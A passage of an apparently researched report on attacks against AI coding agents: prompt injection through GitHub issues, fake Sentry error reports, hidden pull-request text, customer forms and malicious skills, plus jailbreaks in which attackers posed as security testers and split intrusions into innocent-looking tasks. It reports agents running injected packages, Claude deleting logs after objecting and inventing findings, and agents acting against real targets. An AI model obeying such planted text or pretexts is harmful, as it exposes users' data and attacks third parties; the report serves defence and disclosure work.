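Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers say developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but that many probably choose "always allow" instead. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have prevented this leak whatever the issue contained, but it would also stop developers from using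 the agent to copy a fix between projects.

In August 2025, GitHub announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets, partly because of prompt injection (GitHub, 2025). The scan blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it probably would not have stopped the Pacman leak, because a salary and a plan to emigrate don't look like access keys.

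### Agentjacking through error reports

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security showed that an attacker could use text that, unlike issues, developers expect to be machine-generated. The Sentry service collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key only permits sending reports, and Sentry's documentation says it is safe to publish.

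Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through the error-tracking service Sentry, which it calls "agentjacking". Anyone can copy the key that an application uses to send error reports to Sentry and use it to send an invented report. Tenet sent reports with a section that imitated Sentry's own advice on fixing an error and recommended running a particular software package. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the package with the developer's permissions. The package could then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

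*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the package even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Goodside's warning to GPT-3 similarly failed in 2022.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would let an attacker send them invented reports. An attack also requires a developer who has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with errors, which may happen at far fewer organisations. Accounts differ on what Tenet tested. Muncaster writes of more than 100 "real-world targets", whereas Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its reports in controlled testing, with some confirmed cases inside real organisations.

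Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June and published six days later. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the text.

Sentry has a reasonable case. It cannot verify that a crash report from a stranger's browser is genuine, and if it rejected such reports, it would miss most of the errors it exists to collect. Its MCP server could still separate outside text from Sentry's own. That would stop injected text from passing as official advice, although models often follow injected instructions even when they are correctly labeled. Tenet itself attributes the flaw to the models and concludes that only a runtime check on the agent can stop the attack. Tenet sells that kind of product, and its conclusion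 overlooks ordinary limits on which programs an agent may install.

### Pull requests in Azure DevOps

Microsoft had tried this kind of labelling in its MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code, run automated jobs and keep internal documentation. The technique, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that the server applied spotlighting to the tools that read automated jobs and wiki pages, but not to the tool that read pull request descriptions.

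Manifold Security published details of the gap on 21 July 2026. *Microsoft Built the Guardrail. It Just Forgot One Door* (2026) explains that a pull request's author could put text in the description that a browser did not display. A reviewer who asked a coding agent to look at the change would see an ordinary description, while the agent also received the hidden instructions.

The agent then acted with the reviewer's credentials. This matters more in a company than on a public project, because reviewers often have wider access than the people who submit code. A contractor with access to one project could try to reach other projects through a senior colleague's agent. The attacker needs permission to open a pull request, so this threat is narrower than an attack through an error report, which anybody on the internet can send.

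The missing label was an oversight, which Microsoft could correct by labelling the description like the other text. Even then, the server would still depend on the model's judgement.

### Customer forms in Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Business platforms unrelated to programming have the same weakness. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents that work with their documents and records. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes a flaw that Capsule Security found in Copilot Studio agents that process forms from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists.

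An attacker could write instructions in a form field such as "comments". Copilot Studio joined the field's text to the agent's own instructions, much as the programs that led Willison to name prompt injection in 2022 had done. The agent used its access to the company's SharePoint lists to collect customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed them to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the data from being sent.

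Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-21520 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record from January, gives a severity of 7.5. CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw two days later. The record classifies the flaw as command injection. That category is for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command, so it is an awkward fit for instructions in English.

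Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An outsider typed instructions into a public form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent to review the entry, it retrieved many customer records and emailed them out. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but described the leak as "configuration-specific", because its customers could require a person to approve such actions. Capsule replied that people buy autonomous agents to avoid approving each step, and that the default settings were insecure.

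Capsule is right about the defaults. Companies expect a form-handling agent to read forms from strangers, but few of these agents need to email customer records outside the company. A vendor can block such emails by default without asking anyone to approve routine work.

### Skills and ClawHub

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. One skill might explain how a company formats its reports and include a program that produces the charts. The harness typically shows the model a short summary of each installed skill, and the model loads the full instructions when a task needs them. People share skills through online registries. Coding agents also accept plugins, which can bundle skills with commands, scripts and MCP servers.

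Red Hat (2026), the software company, points out that these packages run with the user's full permissions and without a sandbox. A skill can invoke a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the installation. Red Hat adds that a user who reinstalls a package gets the developer's latest version, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

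A malicious skill can work in two ways. It can contain text that persuades the model to do harm, for example by presenting the theft of a password as a routine setup step. The model may refuse, and better-trained models refuse more often. The skill can also contain a program that steals the password when it runs. Resistance to injection does not prevent this, because the model only has to start a script that appears to be part of the task.

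ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, had both problems. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the unauthorised version of Cline installed on developers' machines. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and their documentation listed a "prerequisite" for users to install. On Macs, this was a known password-stealing program. Several of the remaining skills hid a backdoor in otherwise working code.

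The campaign combined persuasion with malware. The documentation had to convince either the user, or an agent following the setup instructions, to install the prerequisite. If the user installed it, the attack was ordinary social engineering carried out through a registry for agents. Once the program was running, neither the user's judgement nor the model's could affect what it stole.

The 12% figure is a share of listings, not installations, and much of it comes from one attacker. Still, little prevented someone from uploading hundreds of malicious packages. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the skills on ClawHub, but its developers warned that such a scan would not recognise a skill that manipulates the agent through ordinary language. Scanners look for harmful programs, and a sentence that misleads a model can look like any other sentence in a manual.

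### Plugin4Shell

Some marketplaces protect users from bad updates by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. In September 2026 the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce the pin.

The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code in Git. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. A Git branch, which is a separate line of work on the same code, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a branch name matches the pinned hash, Git may use the branch instead. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while it reported the approved version. Gemini CLI instead fetched the correct snapshot and then switched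 to other code.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the replacement automatically. The user must already have chosen the plugin, and the attacker must own its repository or have broken into it. Those conditions rule out most strangers, but an attacker who succeeded with a popular plugin would gain access to many machines.

In the Plugin4Shell attack, the harness downloads the wrong code, which can run without the model being deceived. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) discusses Plugin4Shell together with malicious skills and recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. That advice is sensible for an agent that reads hostile text, but it does not address the cause of Plugin4Shell, since an agent with a perfectly reliable model would have been just as vulnerable.

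The flaw also differs from prompt injection in that one check stops every version of the attack. After downloading a plugin, the harness compares the code's actual hash with the pinned one and stops if they differ. An attacker cannot keep changing the code until it passes. Constantin reports that the check takes one line of code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex. By 21 September Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. According to AIR, marketplaces could not fix the flaw for their users, so users had to update the agents themselves.

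A working pin guarantees only that users get the code somebody reviewed. If the reviewer missed a hostile instruction in a skill, users will keep getting that instruction. Pinning also doesn't protect against hostile instructions in tool results, which are new each time.

### Who is responsible for MCP's risks

Companies and researchers disagree about whether these attacks reveal a flaw in MCP or poor choices by the people who use it. Invariant Labs argues that poisoned descriptions reveal a flaw in MCP, which places too much trust in text that users rarely see, and that the protocol, the servers and the clients all need to change. However, it attributes the GitHub leak to a weakness in the agent system as a whole.

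Microsoft places more of the responsibility on the organisations that deploy agents. Its article on the finance department states that the attack exploits no vulnerability in Copilot, only a "trust boundary" that outside tools introduce. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved servers, assign each one an owner, and review any change to a tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions. The MCP specification partly supports this position. Its 2025 versions stated that developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, and recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. They also stated that the protocol itself could not enforce these principles.

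Willison argued in April 2025 that the danger comes from mixing tools that act for the user with untrusted input, which turns the tools into confused deputies. In his view, the protocol worsens an existing weakness by making tools easy to combine, which is its main selling point.

A better protocol could help against some of these attacks but not others, which makes the disagreement easier to settle. MCP could require clients to display full tool descriptions and to ask for approval again when one changes. That would address rug pulls and give careful users a chance to notice a poisoned description. No protocol could address the invented error reports or the Pacman issue, because the agent had to read that text to do what the user asked. The Copilot Studio flaw came from joining a form field to a prompt, which programmers were doing before MCP existed.

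Deployers can reasonably be held responsible for the rest, such as connecting an agent to both a public form and a customer database. But they can review only the changes they find out about. In Microsoft's own example, the team received no notice when the server's description changed. The change came after they had approved the server, so a stricter initial review would not have caught it.

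## Jailbreaks of coding agents by their own users

When users jailbreak a coding agent, the people at risk are usually strangers whose systems the agent could help break into. The user only has to get around the model's safeguards, and doesn't need planted text or a flaw in the harness.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers train the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for ransomware. A product's operator can add rules to the system prompt, the instructions that the harness places before the user's request. Vendors can also run classifiers, separate models that screen what users send and what the main model produces, and block anything that looks dangerous.

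Trained refusals and the system prompt both work through the main model, so one persuasive request can defeat both. A classifier runs separately, so the user also has to keep it from flagging the request or the answer. Users can avoid all of these barriers with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters. Anyone can download such a model, run it without classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing.

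### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because a model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm. A prompt can make these objectives conflict, so that the model could refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. Generalisation is mismatched because a model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

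Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing attacks around them and trying the attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. When the researchers reversed the instructions meant to create a conflict, GPT-4 went back to refusing every request. This is good evidence for the explanation, since an attack can work for reasons its designer did not intend.

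Those models are long out of date, but later work has mostly refined the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates each type of jailbreak to the kinds of language that a model's training covered, to describe more precisely when the safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, on the hypothesis that a model can withstand several techniques separately and still fail when they are combined, because its safety training never included the combination.

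Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, since the conflict between objectives comes from training. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a reason for caution about small classifiers, which may fail to interpret a request that the main model interprets correctly.

### Why coding agents are a distinct case

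Both causes concern requests that a well-trained model ought to recognise as harmful. With a coding agent, the text of the request may not reveal whether it is harmful. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Like intruders, these testers look for exposed services, write code that exploits flaws and try the passwords they find. The tester has the owner's permission, but the model usually can't check that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described the same dilemma for an email assistant that might receive a forged approval.

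Users can also divide a harmful project into steps that are innocent on their own, such as checking whether a login works or listing the tables in a database, which developers do every day. A model or classifier that receives only one of these steps has little evidence that the project is harmful. This can also happen within a coding agent, since agents routinely divide large tasks among sub-agents that each receive only a part.

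Finally, a coding agent can both explain an attack and carry it out, so the user needs less skill and time than with a chatbot. However, the agent's actions leave the vendor a much longer record to examine than a single forbidden answer would.

Users may not need a jailbreak to get coding agents to carry out malicious requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, gave agents based on six models a set of malicious requests to run code, without any jailbreak. With no added defence, the agents complied with 46% to 80% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of this may reflect ambiguity in the requests rather than weak safety training. For example, a request to encrypt files could come from an extortionist or from an owner protecting their own data.

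### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

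The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They had built a framework that divided each attack into technical tasks and assigned these to separate Claude agents without giving them the larger purpose. The group wrote little malicious software and relied mainly on free tools that professional testers use, which it connected to Claude through MCP servers.

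Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person worked for five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person's share was at most about a seventh of the total time, which fits the estimate.

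Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results.

The pretence got past the model's refusals, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for computer attacks.

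Outside critics objected that they could not check any of this. mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic published no code, no records of network traffic and no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruder). mbgsec also asked why Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American service when they had Chinese models.

The complaint about evidence is fair, because the attribution to China and the estimate of Claude's share both rest on records that only Anthropic holds. MITRE, which added the campaign to its catalogue of attacks, describes the group only as "likely" linked to China. The question about motive is weaker, because spies might accept the risk of detection for a better tool. Anthropic has since described other state-linked groups that made the same choice, and its later accounts include indicators of compromise.

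### The Mexican government breach

Outsiders have been able to examine a 2026 case much more closely, because Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found publicly accessible records of an attack on the Mexican government, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. According to Live Science, the attack affected nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

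The attacker claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay people for finding flaws in their systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude objected when the attacker told it to delete logs and hide the command history, and called those instructions "red flags". The objection was sound, since authorised testers normally have to show the client what they did. But Claude eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

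SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SC Media describes one attacker, whereas Live Science describes a small group.

Gambit asked a second security company, Dragos, to examine a related intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos found that Claude planned the intrusion and developed the tools, while OpenAI's models did analytical work. This evidence is considerably stronger than Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign because two companies worked from the attacker's own files.

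Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. The case suggests that a model's refusal is most useful as a warning to someone who can close the account, because the user can keep trying until someone does.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and finds the automated methods of the 2025 campaign among every class of attacker investigated. One attacker, a Russian-speaking espionage operator, targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents tested the operator's malware against security products and rebuilt it when it was detected. The operator stepped in mainly to revise the Claude Code skills that controlled the work.

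### Classifiers, bounties and wrongly refused work

Stricter classifiers let vendors block more jailbreaks, but they also block more legitimate requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured this trade-off in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding one, but the version they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic opened a revised version to the public, a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

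The bounties concerned weapons such as chemical agents, which few people have a good reason to ask about in detail. Computer security is harder to filter because many developers need to write or study attack code, so an equally strict classifier would probably block much more legitimate work.

Bounties expose some weaknesses before criminals find them, but an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety because new methods keep appearing. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested more than thirty advanced models by December 2025. All were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

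Companies that build products on somebody else's model can't retrain it, but they control the system prompt. Wu and colleagues added security instructions based on known attacks to the system prompt and compared the results with those of Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Defence | Malicious execution requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
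| Instructions covering all threats | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% |
| Instructions for a group of related threats | 36.2% |
| Instructions for one known threat | 14.5% |

The general instructions did about as well as the classifier and didn't require running a second model. Narrower instructions worked better because they could give more detail in the same space, but an operator rarely knows in advance which threat to expect. The general instructions also reduced the severity of the malware that agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

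Wu and colleagues then repeated the tests with two known kinds of jailbreak. The instructions still did better than the other defences at preventing agents from writing malware, but no longer did better at preventing harmful commands. The jailbreaks were not adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

The instructions caused agents to wrongly refuse only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on average. The tasks came from a general software benchmark and did not include penetration testing, where wrong refusals are probably more common. The team also counted only refusals and did not check whether the agents completed the tasks as well as they did without the instructions.

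### Account monitoring and verified access

A vendor that reviews an account's activity over days or weeks can notice a pattern that no single request reveals. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign this way, though each separate task looked legitimate. Reviewing activity over time should also help against automated searches for jailbreaks, which typically fail many times before succeeding.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on computer attacks. It used their behaviour to update its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. The number of bans does not indicate how many attackers went unnoticed.

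Monitoring works less well when attackers use somebody else's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. The activist mixed these requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners, who paid for the activist's use as well as their own. Another group obtained API keys through prompt injection, by planting instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, and then used the keys to attack other targets. Prompt injection can therefore give attackers the means to misuse a model as well as access to a victim's data.

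Verified access is meant to reduce the burden of restrictions on legitimate users. Security professionals prove who they are, and the vendor relaxes some restrictions for their accounts. OpenAI introduced one such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Verification lets the vendor check a user's claim to be a penetration tester, which the model cannot do from a prompt alone. However, it is easier to verify someone's identity than to verify that a particular client has agreed to a particular test, and a verified account is more valuable to steal. Anthropic found criminals looking for a way into restricted models through trusted-access programmes, AI vendors and outside evaluators. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

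Even a trustworthy user loses some protection when restrictions are relaxed. In a 2026 exercise with seven models, the AI Security Institute had the developers' classifiers switched off and gave the agents internet access so they could work as a human attacker would. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Classifiers can block a harmful command whether the user wanted it or the model chose it, so a verified tester working without them needs other limits, such as a sandbox that can reach only the client's systems.

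### What the safeguards hold back

In November 2026, the AI Security Institute tested what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, could do without its safeguards. It gave the model a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The range followed many of the usual recommendations for defence. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers had planted a way into earlier ranges but not into this one.

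| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Ana Maria Constantin's article *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 76%, by the same 95% interval that Isbarov and colleagues used, but even that would be high against a well-defended network.

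The test conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during the fifteen hours a typical run took.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

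The test shows that a jailbreak is now much more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025. The operators of that year's espionage campaign had to approve each stage and check for invented results. In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra worked without help, for the price of a hotel room, and broke into a better-defended network than the institute had used before. The test had no matching runs with the safeguards on, so it can't show how much of this ability a jailbreak would recover.

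Developers also cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack computers without weakening its other abilities. After testing GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the institute concluded that this ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Coding agents need both for ordinary work.

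Anthropic found no cyberattacks up to August 2026 that used its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and attributes this partly to their stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but attackers who avoided detection would not appear in its records, and the weaker Claude models were evidently good enough for the attacks it did find.

The safeguards' protection against these abilities may also be temporary. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, by mid-2027 people could be running an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no vendor to refuse their requests or close their accounts. The institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

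## How the weaknesses are reported, classified and fixed

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in coding agents and report them through a process that software companies built for ordinary bugs. The researcher notifies the vendor privately, the vendor's staff reproduce the fault and rate its severity, programmers write a patch, and the vendor publishes an advisory with a CVE number. The process was designed for faults that occur every time and can be removed from the code, but prompt injection often meets neither condition.

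### From private report to public advisory

A researcher first has to work out whom to notify. A coding agent combines a model, a harness, an editor and often several MCP servers, and different companies may own them. GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot direct reports of flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code to Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* directs reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A fix may also fail to reach everyone who uses the same code. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws in the AI code editor Windsurf to its developer in May 2025. Google later licensed Windsurf's code and built its own editor, Antigravity, on it. His post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity still had the flaws.

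The vendor then has to separate serious reports from a growing number of weak ones. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub attributes part of the growth to AI tools and asks for a working demonstration of harm with every report. This filter suits ordinary bugs, but an injection that worked for the researcher may not work when the reviewer tries it. According to The Next Web, GitHub first dismissed the Copilot attack in Guan's Comment and Control as a known issue that it "could not reproduce", but later paid a bounty.

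OpenAI (2026) deals with this variation by setting a threshold. An injection by a third party must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. The rule gives reviewers something to check, but the result depends on how many attempts they make, which the rule leaves open. Suppose an attack really works 60% of the time and a reviewer tries it five times. The chance of seeing no more than two successes is

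0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32

so the reviewer would wrongly reject the report about a third of the time. An attack can also be dangerous well below the threshold. If it works in 10% of attempts and the attacker can make twenty independent ones, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Severity scores leave out the probability that a model will follow text planted by an attacker. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, published a flaw in its AI code editor, Kiro, as CVE-2026-10591. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists the values behind the flaw's CVSS version 4 score of 8.6. They describe an attacker who needs no account, an attack of low complexity that requires some action by the user, and severe damage to the victim's machine. None of them represents the probability that the model follows the planted text.

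A CVE record mainly lists which versions users need to replace, which works well when the fix is in the harness. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) directs Kiro users to install version 0.11 and lists no workaround. A fix to a model is harder to record, because a vendor can change the model on its servers without changing the version number of the program on the user's machine.

Other databases copy these records, sometimes with mistakes. Lutra Security's copy lists every Kiro version below 11 as vulnerable, so a scanner that relied on it would flag fixed versions such as 1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10591* describes Kiro as a cloud service that AWS fixes on its own servers, but Kiro is a desktop program that users have to update.

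### What the bounty programmes pay for

A vendor's bounty rules are the clearest statement of what it regards as a vulnerability. The table summarises the rules for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Microsoft's rules cover its consumer Copilot, which is a different product from GitHub's coding assistant.

| Vendor | Injection reports that can qualify | Examples of what does not qualify | Jailbreaks |
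|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways around Claude Code's approval prompt for commands | File changes after the user has switched on automatic acceptance of edits | Separate email address |
| OpenAI | Planted text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and causes harm | Bypasses of content rules without demonstrable harm | Occasional private programmes |
| Google | Injections that cause a harmful action or steal data | Flaws on its list of known issues in Antigravity | Outside its original AI bounty |
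| Microsoft | Injections that affect someone other than the attacker | Leaks of the system prompt | Separate category for harmful content |
| GitHub | Injections that reach another repository or act without a required confirmation | Proof only that outside text can influence Copilot's output | No specific rule |

The vendors broadly agree that a report has to show damage, not just influence over a model. This rule is practical because researchers could otherwise claim a reward for every new wording that fools the same model. GitHub's version has a gap, however. When Isbarov and colleagues made Claude overlook a security flaw in a code review, the agent stayed within its repository and did nothing that required confirmation. A similar attack on Copilot would probably not qualify for a reward, even though it could lead a maintainer to merge the flawed code.

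Anthropic adds in its May 2026 policy that other software may run the files Claude Code changes in automatic mode, and that the user who enabled the mode is responsible for this. That exclusion covers much of the behaviour in Marzouk's IDEsaster study, where an editor acted on a file that an agent had written. The policy also sets a discretionary reward of $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to document a risk. If this rule already applied in November 2025, it would explain why Guan received $100 for a flaw that Anthropic rated 9.4 out of 10, since the company responded partly by updating its documentation.

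Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for code injection but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category whose name is closest to prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest award among them, so researchers have a strong incentive to show what a prompt injection can make the agent do.

Jailbreaks go through other reporting channels because they are hard to judge as bugs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that they usually affect only the user's own session, and that duplicates are hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Injections can affect people other than the attacker. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples that Google's newer programme covers, such as planted text that makes Google's home assistant unlock a door.

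Jailbreaks are easier to reward when the bounty sets a specific goal. For OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

Vendors that assign prompt injections and jailbreaks to different teams may send a report to the wrong one. Rehberger showed that an injection could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first called this a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, and later acknowledged that such leaks belonged in its bounty programme. Willison had complained about the confusion between injection and jailbreaking as a matter of terminology, but it can also delay a fix.

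### How OWASP and MITRE classify prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. In the edition of 4 August 2026, prompt injection ranked first for the third time in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone.

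Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking because of how OWASP weighted its evidence. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, but according to Cyber Security News, these made up only about 25% of the weight and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. OWASP argues that fewer clean cases reach public databases because companies work hard to stop injections. That may be true, but the count is also low simply because vendors close many reports without publishing anything and other reports enter the databases under a different name.

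MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue that supplies those names. Each CWE number identifies a type of mistake rather than a single flaw. *CWE-1427*, which dates from November 2024, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE files it under command injection and warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may need a different entry. The official entry may therefore not fit indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for coding agents.

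MITRE's advice also shows the influence of older bugs. It rates removing misleading input as highly effective, and gives the example of a program that expects two catalogue numbers and rejects anything else. This check works because catalogue numbers have a fixed format, but bug reports do not. The advice on testing suits models better. MITRE tells developers to run each test several times and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

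GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists only 19 vulnerabilities, the newest from August 2026. The flaws in Marzouk's study alone had received 24 CVE numbers by December 2025, so most injection flaws must be classified elsewhere. AWS's flaw in Kiro, for example, is classified under incorrect permissions. That label fits the mistake AWS could correct, but anyone who counts prompt injections by CWE number will miss the flaw.

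OWASP's list reflects the same concern with permissions. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly. OWASP also has a separate list for agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first, a term that describes indirect injection much better than MITRE's description does.

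### Rehberger's August 2025 disclosures

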